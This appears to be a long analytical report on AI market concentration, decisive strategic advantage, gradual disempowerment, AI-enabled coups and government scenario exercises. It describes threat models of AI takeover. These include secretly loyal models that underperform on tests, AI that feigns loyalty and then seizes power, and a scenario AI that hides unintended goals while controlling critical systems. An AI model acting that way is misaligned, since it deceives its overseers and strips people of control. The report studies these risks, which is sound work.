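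Another test compares groups at the same level of adoption instead of on the same date. Small firms are following the same curve as large firms if they add users as quickly at 30 percent adoption as large firms did, and a different curve if they are much slower. Statistical agencies could also test depth of use by recording how many tasks firms hand over to AI and how much they spend on it per employee, then checking whether late adopters go through the same stages as early ones. For employment, the equivalent test would be whether hiring in an industry that adopts AI in 2028 changes as it did in the industries that adopted it in 2025.

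Even if firms share the same curve, it might change before they all complete it. A firm that adopts AI in 2029 will start with that year's models. If these can install themselves, check their own work and deal with the firm's old software, late adopters could skip years of the curve, much as Japanese workshops skipped steam power. But early adopters will have had four more years to reorganise around AI, and some may be using it to take the late adopters' customers.

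## Evidence on who controls AI: one leader or many

Most firms that use AI rent it from a handful of companies, which depend on a few chipmakers. Control of AI can therefore look concentrated or widely shared, depending on which part of the industry one measures and whether one counts companies or countries.

### Chip design and manufacture

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. A market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

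In the second quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the world market for making chips to other companies' designs, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) gives the next four shares as 5.9 percent for Samsung, 5.4 for SMIC, 3.9 for UMC and 3.2 for GlobalFoundries. The index is then

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,350

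The remaining manufacturers are all smaller and together could add fewer than 30 points to the index. This market also includes chips for phones and cars. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the index for AI chips alone would be close to 10,000.

AI chip design is slightly less concentrated. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five designers by the total computing power of the chips they shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia had 65.5 percent, Google about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and Huawei 3 percent. The index is about 4,820.

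Neither TSMC nor Nvidia has anything close to a decisive strategic advantage, because each depends on others. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia needs TSMC's factories and the US government's permission to sell its best chips to China. Any of the three companies could do enormous damage by refusing to supply its customers, but none could use that threat to run the world. The index measures a supplier's market share, but not how long buyers could manage without that supplier or whether it could resist a government that used force against it.

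### Computing power by country and by company

A *TIME* essay cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of each country's share of the new AI computing capacity added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026. The United States received about 72 percent, China 10 percent and all other countries 18 percent, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Squaring each country's percentage share and adding the results gives a concentration index between about 5,280, if the other 18 percent was split into small shares among many countries, and about 5,610, if it all went to one.

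The American share has been rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported by Taiwan's SunMedia (2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

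Counting by company gives a different result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If the five owned equal amounts, they would add only about 1,000 points to a company-level concentration index. If they all acted as one, they would add 71², or about 5,040. Whether they should be counted as one power or five depends on whether someone, most plausibly the US government, can make them act together.

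A country must keep adding chips to hold a lead in computing power. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so about 70 percent of it is less than a year old. If the United States got no new chips for a year while world capacity kept growing at this rate, its share would fall from 72 percent to 22 percent. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile, citing limits on the electricity grid, permits and political opposition at home. It adds that China is mobilising to catch up and that Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital.

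### The strongest models

A few closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, are ahead of all others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked closed models first to fourth on 1 September 2026 and open-weight models fifth to eighth. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. The developers are in very few countries. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the leading models in Epoch's database.

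The time others take to match the leading model is a better measure of who leads here than market share, because a laboratory can have the most capable model without having sold it to anyone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

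Epoch found that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills. Its score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The two figures differ partly because they measure different abilities. Raschka used an index of general ability, and open-weight models seem to lag further in hacking. Epoch AI also found a shorter delay on its own general index, where the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. The delay also varies within cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2. The model was four months behind on short tasks that each needed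 a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Epoch's estimate dates from 16 October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights later, on 4 November, when Raschka's gap was 64 days. No better open-weight model followed, so the gap grew by a day every day and reached 93 days by December. Because the gap rises steadily and drops with each release, it can change a lot within a few weeks, and an average over several months is a better guide to the trend than a single day's figure.

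Both estimates may understate how far ahead the leading companies are. Raschka points out that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Applications, armies and governments

Applications are much harder to summarise in one number, because software for law firms does not compete with software for hospitals. They also rely on models and chips, whose markets are concentrated. If 100 equally large companies sold AI software to law firms, the index for that market would be 100, which is extremely competitive. If these companies rented their models in equal amounts from four developers, the index for models would be 2,500, and if one manufacturer made all the chips, the index for chips would be 10,000. Four developers is a realistic number, since Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive companies that sell access to closed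 models. It describes the open-weight market as far more crowded, but with users heavily concentrated on a few models.

The military can have a similar number of AI suppliers to other industries but a quite different balance of power. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Based on those maximum values, the concentration index was 2,500, and it would rise to 3,333 if one of the four dropped out. This nearly happened, or may have happened in part. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to insist on limits to the military use of its models. Law firms and software companies have many potential partners, but a company that sells AI for American weapons has only one domestic customer, the government,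 which also makes the law. The index is a rough guide even to concentration among suppliers, because the maximum value of a contract doesn't show how much the armed forces use a model.

### How a government can turn a company's lead into a national one

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, writes that the order applied to "any foreign national" inside or outside the country, including those employed by Anthropic. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the company shut the models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the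 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. The government then lifted the controls on Anthropic, and Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026).

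An executive order that June had also called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the framework a de facto licensing system. It also noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with other governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

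These events are evidence on whether five American companies count as one power. For 19 days the government decided, by letter, who could use a private company's best models. But it only denied people access. To turn a company's lead into a national one, a government would also have to use the models itself or direct the company's work, and an export control does neither. This one even caused American users to lose access.

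Denying access also works only if the people affected have no good substitute. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to maintain while comparable models were available elsewhere. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so it may have got what it wanted.

Published weights are much harder to control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, though export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate. The US and Chinese governments can't recall copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, but either can make it harder to buy the computers needed to run a million copies at once.

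### One supplier in a country, several in the world

A country can face a single supplier while the world has several. If five companies were each the only supplier in two of ten equally large countries, every country's concentration index would be 10,000, while the world's would be 2,000. Something like this could happen if governments banned foreign models, only one model worked well in a country's language, or a ministry had put all its records into one company's system.

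The supplier's power depends on how quickly the country could switch. If cut off, the country could install an open-weight model and, on Raschka's estimate, lose about three months of general progress. Money might not be the obstacle. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model with similar scores on short hacking tasks. But the country would need chips, engineers and time to test the new model before trusting it with tax records or hospital appointments. A government that also rented all its computing power from its foreign model supplier would have hardly any protection against a cutoff.

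Several suppliers may also be subject to the same government, so for a buyer abroad, the number of governments able to withdraw a model can matter more than the number of companies selling one. Between 26 June and 1 July, the American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI overlapped. A Brazilian bank that had signed contracts with both to avoid depending on either would have lost Anthropic's two best models and needed the US government's approval to get OpenAI's newest one. It could still have used older American models or Chinese ones.

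### Would a decisive lead override local balance?

All of this assumes that no one is strong enough to overrule everyone else. People who think the balance of power in AI is ultimately global argue that if one actor had a decisive strategic advantage, competition among suppliers in Brazil or a balance between two armies in Asia would last only as long as that actor allowed it. A forecaster who counted suppliers would see a multipolar market until that actor intervened.

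A short takeoff makes this more plausible, because it turns a small delay into a large difference in ability. Suppose a follower goes through the same takeoff as the leader some months later, and both make steady progress. The table shows how much of the takeoff the follower has left when the leader finishes.

| Length of takeoff | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
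| 18 months | 17% | 39% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% |
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |

The 18-month case is the full-speed takeoff in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If progress accelerated towards the end, the follower would be further behind than these figures show. The leader may also have far more computing power. If it had seven times as much, which is roughly the ratio of the American share to the Chinese share, it could run seven times as many copies even if both sides had the same model.

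But the leader has three or seven months to use its advantage before the follower finishes too. Its lead is decisive only if this is enough time to turn better AI into the power to stop everyone else. If doing so requires new factories and fleets of drones, it might take two years, and a three-month lead would be far too short. If software alone is enough, for example because the leader can break into its rivals' data centres and keep their AI projects from finishing, a few weeks might do. The leader could then lengthen its lead and have time to build the factories. People who believe that polarity is global therefore need to show only that a leader can extend a lead of months, not that anyone will have a lead of several years.

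Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader can disable each one with 98 percent reliability. On average six survive, and the chance that none does is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The leader would need about 99.965 percent reliability per warhead to have a 90 percent chance of disabling them all. Even a very large advantage in ability might fall short of that, so a rival several years behind in AI could still deter an attack.

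But the calculation treats each warhead as a separate problem, which may be too optimistic. Warheads share command networks, and submarines hide in similar ways, so a single discovery might disable most of them at once. Superhuman AI would be well suited to making such a discovery. However, the leader could not rehearse the attack on the real system, and a mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its cities. Deterrence also works best against open attack. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war because foreign AI has bankrupted its companies, or because it suspects that foreign AI helped a faction friendly to the leader win power.

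Supply chains restrain the leader in a different way. The United States has most of the world's computing power, but the chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. If these suppliers cut off the United States alone, its share would fall quickly, as calculated earlier. That would seriously hinder a leader that needed two more years of growing capacity to dominate its rivals, but would hardly affect one that could do so in three months with the chips it had. A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would instead stop growth almost everywhere, leaving the United States with roughly its present share. Dependence on a supplier restrains the leader much less when its rivals depend on the same supplier.

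Imitation makes long leads harder to keep, and there is good evidence that it has been fast. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that open models took about 16 months to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 to July 2024), but only about seven months to match its successor GPT-4o (May to December 2024). In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed to between four and seven months.

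Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe what a lead of this length can achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which they call the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and anyone could download it. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's own testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 highly for hacking. The five-month lead was long enough to repair a great deal of software, and nobody used it to stop Z.ai.

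A rival can be dangerous even while it trails the leader. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A leader that had put AI in charge of its power grid and banks would have a lot to lose from a rival six months behind.

Imitation can keep the world multipolar only if the delay stays shorter than the time the leader needs to act. Three months may be short enough if domination requires factories, but it is too long if software can achieve it in weeks. The measured delays also come from a period when the leading companies sold their models, or at least described them publicly, so rivals could study the results. A laboratory that secretly used its best model only for its own research could get much further ahead before rivals knew the model existed.

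Nuclear deterrence could leave the world multipolar for the great powers but unipolar for many weaker countries. A leader in AI that did not dare to coerce a nuclear-armed rival might still be able to impose its will on dozens of countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on their behalf. It would not have a decisive strategic advantage, because at least one state could still refuse its demands.

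## Gradual and abrupt loss of human control: political arguments and comparisons

Several states could be evenly matched while the people of each one lost control of it, so the balance of power between states does not determine who governs inside them. Nobody has yet observed a country losing control to AI, slowly or suddenly. The case for expecting it and the case for thinking that some countries would escape both rest on argument and on comparisons with other political changes.

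### Why institutions serve people

Governments and companies do much of what people want because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people. A government whose citizens were sick, uneducated or rebellious would run short of taxes, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence by offering a more competitive alternative to humans in almost every role.

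Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike would threaten 80 percent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies bring in another $400 billion, the same strike would threaten only 16 percent. The government could then afford to ignore the strikers, even if they are as skilled and well paid as before.

In the economy, people who lose their wages buy less, so companies have less reason to make what those people want, and AI systems take over decisions about what to build. In culture, AI produces more of the news, art and companionship that form people's opinions. A culture that harmed its members used to suffer as a result, because it needed their work, but a society whose economy ran on AI could adopt an ideology that was terrible for people and stay rich. In the state, AI drafts laws, advises ministers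 and does the work of officials, until the humans who sign the decisions can no longer judge them.

Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that rely on AI can spend their profits to influence politics, governments that depend on AI revenue have less reason to restrain those companies, and a public that gets its opinions from AI may see nothing wrong with this.

Whether the losses snowball depends on how much further loss each one causes. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose 10 percent of their influence and each loss causes another half as large. The losses are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 percent. If each loss is instead a tenth larger than the one before, people have no influence left by the eighth round. Nobody has measured the actual ratio between one loss and the next, and it could be low in one country and high in another.

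Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect the loss of human control to be global, mainly because firms and states that kept slower, more expensive humans in charge would lose ground to competitors that did not. They expect it to be permanent because people would have lost the means to reverse it. Strikes would be ineffective if nobody needed the workers, and security forces run by AI could hold off a revolt.

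### The comparison with oil states

States that live on oil revenue are the closest real examples of governments that can do without their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that taxing AI instead of workers could have the same effect. It overstates the poverty in these states when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose citizens have public services and subsidies but little say in who governs them. People can therefore lose political influence without losing their income, and a government may pay them well not to object.

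Political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to authoritarian rule. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) concludes there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) followed individual countries over long periods and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in ways researchers have not measured. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about AI and political power, makes the same objection to contrasting Norway with the Congo.

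Even if Ross is right, the finding is about existing dictatorships. It suggests that AI revenue would do most to entrench rulers who are already unaccountable, while established democracies might cope better. That is more a reason to expect countries to take different paths than to expect them all to end up in the same place.

AI also differs from oil in ways that make it look more dangerous. Even a very rich ruler of an oil state needs people to fight, guard prisons and keep records, but AI might do all of that. Oil states have also always had neighbours that depended on their own workers, which gave dissidents somewhere to go and an example to point to. Dissidents would have neither if every state came to depend on AI instead.

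Oil is worse than AI in another respect. An oil field keeps most of its value while the owner does nothing, whereas an AI company has to stay ahead of rivals developing something better or cheaper. If competition drives down profits, governments may have less to tax than they hoped, and may depend on ordinary taxpayers for longer.

### Which humans lose control

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a dictator who ignores the citizens is still a human in control. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to humans. The likely result is then an extreme concentration of power among a few people. Davidson guesses that if developers align AI with what people intend, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme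 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A reply under the essay, apparently by Jan Kulveit, questions whether ownership would protect anyone. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is used. Davidson answers that the people at the top would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. That requires the advisers to work for those people rather than for the institution, and those people to listen to unwelcome advice.

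*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. One group can have this ability while another has lost it. A president with obedient AI officials might have more control than any predecessor, while citizens have almost none. Gradual disempowerment and continued human control could then both be true of the same country at the same time, because they would describe different people.

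### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual change can also end abruptly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A *decisive* risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

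Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news has destroyed trust, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

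In Kasirzadeh's scenario the economy and the state break down, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may work extremely well but no longer for people. A rich, orderly country whose citizens had no influence would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account and count against Kasirzadeh's.

The scenario also shows why blocs with separate systems may still suffer the same fate. By 2040 an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one have their own technology, currencies and trade rules, yet the attack and its consequences reach far beyond either. Rival blocs can stay on different paths only if a failure in one does not bring down the other.

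One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide within weeks, but not that the damage would be irreversible, since the same connected world developed vaccines within a year and recovered.

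### Resistance and different speeds

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and assume that society would slide towards disaster without resisting. People who lose their jobs or their say might organise, strike or vote for restrictions. In the invented numbers above, such resistance would make each loss smaller than the one before, and the process would stop.

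Resistance and regulation would also differ between countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's welfare states and labour laws might soften the effects of job losses, that the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it, and that the United States leaves more to companies. AI would therefore spread at different speeds, and its effects would diverge between political systems.

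The evidence for this is historical and interpretive, and Jedlička calls the analogies mainly heuristic, meaning they help people think about AI but do not predict what it will do. Some also support the opposite conclusion. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but mechanisation went ahead, so these episodes are good evidence that people will resist but only weak evidence that they will succeed.

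Jedlička also uses railways to show how early decisions fix a technology's path. Before the Civil War, American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges (the distance between the rails), and the Union's victory helped to make one standard. The gauges converged because railways gain so much from connecting to each other. Yet the older main lines in Spain still have a wider gauge than those in France, so differences can last when a border separates the networks and governments accept the drawbacks.

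Current differences in AI rules are also weak evidence that countries will follow different paths, because rules can change quickly. The US government relied mostly on voluntary measures until June 2026, when it forced two leading models off the market. Strict control of AI by a ruling party also need not preserve public control, since the party could use AI to make itself less dependent on everyone else.

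This critique mainly shows that a single global path is an assumption that needs defending. It does not show that branching is more likely than Kulveit and colleagues think, since they could accept every historical example and reply that competition will eventually erase the differences. Jedlička also leaves open the possibility of a sudden takeover and allows that several trajectories may unfold in parallel.

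### Different countries on different paths

One country might lose control overnight, another over decades, and a third not at all. In response to the example of the powerless British king, a commenter on Davidson's essay cited the decline of European monarchy as a precedent. The English beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to the others. By analogy, AI systems might seize a few countries by force, which might lead other governments to give up control gradually and without a fight.

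Whether a cautious country could keep humans in charge depends partly on how much growth it would give up. Such a country might grow by 3 percent a year. If a rival economy that starts at the same size hands control to AI and grows by 10 percent a year, it will be 1.9 times as large as the cautious one after ten years. If the rival grows by 30 percent a year, it will be about ten times as large. The cautious country could tolerate the smaller gap, especially if it had nuclear weapons or strong allies. The larger gap would make it hard to keep talented people, buy advanced technology or maintain a credible army.

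Falling behind does not always force a government to change. North Korea has stayed far poorer than South Korea for decades without copying it. But North Koreans have suffered greatly as a result, and few voters in a democracy would choose such hardship.

A cautious state could also copy its rivals' use of AI without giving up control, for example by letting AI design weapons but still requiring a human decision to go to war. The pressure to give up that decision would be strongest where speed matters most, as in missile defence or repelling a cyberattack, because waiting for a person to approve each step could mean losing. Courts and elections do not need to act as fast. Competition might therefore push every army towards automation while leaving large differences between countries in who makes the law.

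Governments might also agree not to race. Davidson thinks this is feasible because few states lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish cheating. But the same essay says an agreement could fail because a country would have to inspect the code and training data of a rival's AI to trust it, and the rival would refuse for fear of giving away its secrets. An agreement would be even harder to reach if twenty companies in several blocs were close to the lead.

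### When dependence makes a seizure easier

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this need. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, leak plans or go on strike, but AI systems that obey one person would not.

Suppose a coup needs the help of five commanders, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing. The plotter has about a 3 percent chance of getting all five. If the army replaces the commanders one at a time with AI systems that obey the plotter, the chance rises to 6, 13, 25, 50 and finally 100 percent. Most of the increase comes from the last two replacements, so years of automation might pass with little apparent danger. Real officers do not decide independently. Many will join whichever side they expect to win,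 which could make the change even more abrupt.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The systems might openly obey one leader, or be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A plotter might hack them, or might secretly build a new robot army. The first three require the armed forces to have already deployed military AI. Most of these coups, though not all, therefore require gradual dependence on AI first.

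Each task that people hand over to AI also leaves them less able to notice a threat, agree on a response and carry it out, a process sometimes called a *disempowerment spiral*. People may become unable to regain control well before they have lost all of it. For example, a government could believe it was still in charge until it tried to switch a system off and failed.

A coup by humans could be a step towards losing control to AI. Forethought points out that a plotter might rely on AI systems that only pretended to be loyal. If the coup succeeded, the systems could later seize power from its leader.

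But gradual dependence could also make a seizure harder or less likely. If a state used systems from many independent suppliers, nobody could take over by corrupting just one. And AI systems already gaining influence peacefully might have little reason to risk an open attack.

### When a shock speeds up delegation

A sudden event can start or accelerate a slow loss of control. Forethought warns that war could push armies into deploying AI before testing it properly, and that leaders might use emergency powers during a pandemic or natural disaster to put AI into government with little oversight. Surveillance measures during the COVID-19 pandemic are a partial precedent, since they sped up the adoption of AI-based monitoring, according to work by David Lyon that Kasirzadeh cites.

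The shock itself need not involve a loss of control. For example, a cyberattack could disable a country's hospitals, and the government could let an AI system change their networks without human approval for 30 days. If the system works well, the hospitals might move the engineers who used to do this to other jobs by the end of the month, and ending the arrangement would then look more dangerous than extending it. After a few emergencies like this, the country could have handed over more authority than its legislature would have approved in a single vote.

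A shock could just as well reverse the process. After a failed coup that used military robots, the public might demand that human soldiers replace the robots. Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", in which fear or expectation of advanced AI causes an upheaval before the technology arrives. The upheaval might stop AI development, or a government might crush the upheaval and become more secure than before. The same event could therefore push two countries in opposite directions, depending on whom the public blamed and whether anyone could still act on it.

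### Where coexistence ends

Human extinction would end all of these local paths. So would a worldwide takeover by AI systems or by people using them, because no country would still have a government able to refuse. Humans could abruptly lose control in one place and keep it in another only before such an event, or if it never happens.

A takeover could begin in a single country. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that accompanied Forethought's study, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the country that leads in AI and expand from there. At first this would look like a national crisis, and other countries would continue on their own paths. If the new rulers had a decisive advantage over other states, they would soon take over those countries too.

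Having many countries protects people against failures that stay local, but it can also provide more places for a global failure to begin. Suppose ten countries have AI powerful enough to start a worldwide takeover, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of starting one in any year. The chance that none does so in thirty years is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. The real risk might be smaller because the countries could stop one another, but nine careful countries would not be enough if the tenth could overpower them all.

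The global disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues expect would also end the coexistence of rival scenarios, but more slowly than an abrupt loss of control would. People would lose influence in one country after another, and there might be no agreed date on which this happened in the last one.

### Signs to look for

Heavy use of AI does not by itself show that people have lost control. A hospital may use AI all day and still have doctors who overrule it. If staff at a benefits office reversed 8 percent of an AI system's decisions in one year and 0.5 percent five years later, the system might have improved, or the staff might have stopped checking. The office could find out which by inserting cases with known mistakes and counting how many the staff caught.

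Other signs of gradual disempowerment would be a fall in the share of government revenue that depends on people's work, agencies that could no longer function for a week without AI, and elections that stopped changing policy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in the armed forces the decline in human control may be too subtle to detect before humans have given up authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time, which could reveal a trend that no single inspection would show.

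Data from chatbots may give an earlier but weaker indication. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations, considers whether people come to believe something false or make value judgements that are not really their own. It does not count following an AI's advice as a loss of power in itself. The study distinguishes these effects from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Chatbots could mislead many users while their country's elections still worked, or elections could stop working while few users were misled.

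Most signs of an approaching seizure of power show that someone has the opportunity to attempt one. They include one person being able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, a single company supplying most of the systems, executives having unmonitored access to the strongest models, and auditors finding hidden loyalties in AI models. A long quiet period would be less reassuring than it is for gradual change, because plotters would try to hide their activity. Forethought notes that they could instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

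The evidence would support Jedlička's view only if countries with similar levels of AI use but different institutions diverged on measures such as these and stayed apart. It would support Kulveit and colleagues' view if cautious governments dropped their safeguards soon after less cautious rivals pulled ahead. The governments' stated reasons would matter, since a government might also relax its rules because the systems had become safer. After an emergency, the most informative evidence would be whether authority given to the AI systems returned to people, and whether anyone still knew how to do the work.

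## Scenario exercises and expert forecasts

Governments and think tanks often prepare for AI by writing *scenarios*, descriptions of several plausible futures, usually without probabilities. In surveys, people estimate how likely each future is. Both methods tend to describe one future at a time for the whole world or a whole country, so they don't easily represent a future in which industries or countries take different paths.

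### How the UK government built its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five futures to test their policies against. It updates a set that the office made in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They first chose five factors that were very important and very uncertain: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would treat one another. For each factor, they described two extreme outcomes for 2030.

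Five factors with two outcomes each can combine in 32 ways. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or contradictory, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. They were not voting on likelihood, so a future missing from the final set may be as probable as one in it.

For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a separate factor and scored all six factors from 1 to 5. The scores are relative to what seems possible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026.

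| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations restrict what it may do elsewhere, and it adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but open-weight models almost catch up with closed ones. This gives both businesses and criminals cheap AI that they can adapt to their needs.

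In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, but people still supervise it and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and employers use AI mainly to replace staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and from 2029 outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The leading system has goals its developers never intended, hides them, and already controls critical systems.

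The office states that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. Including elements of each could mean that Britain resembles Slow Burn while the United States resembles Take-Off, in which case the scenarios would coexist. It could also mean that the whole world combines the capability of one scenario with the cooperation of another, which would be a sixth scenario.

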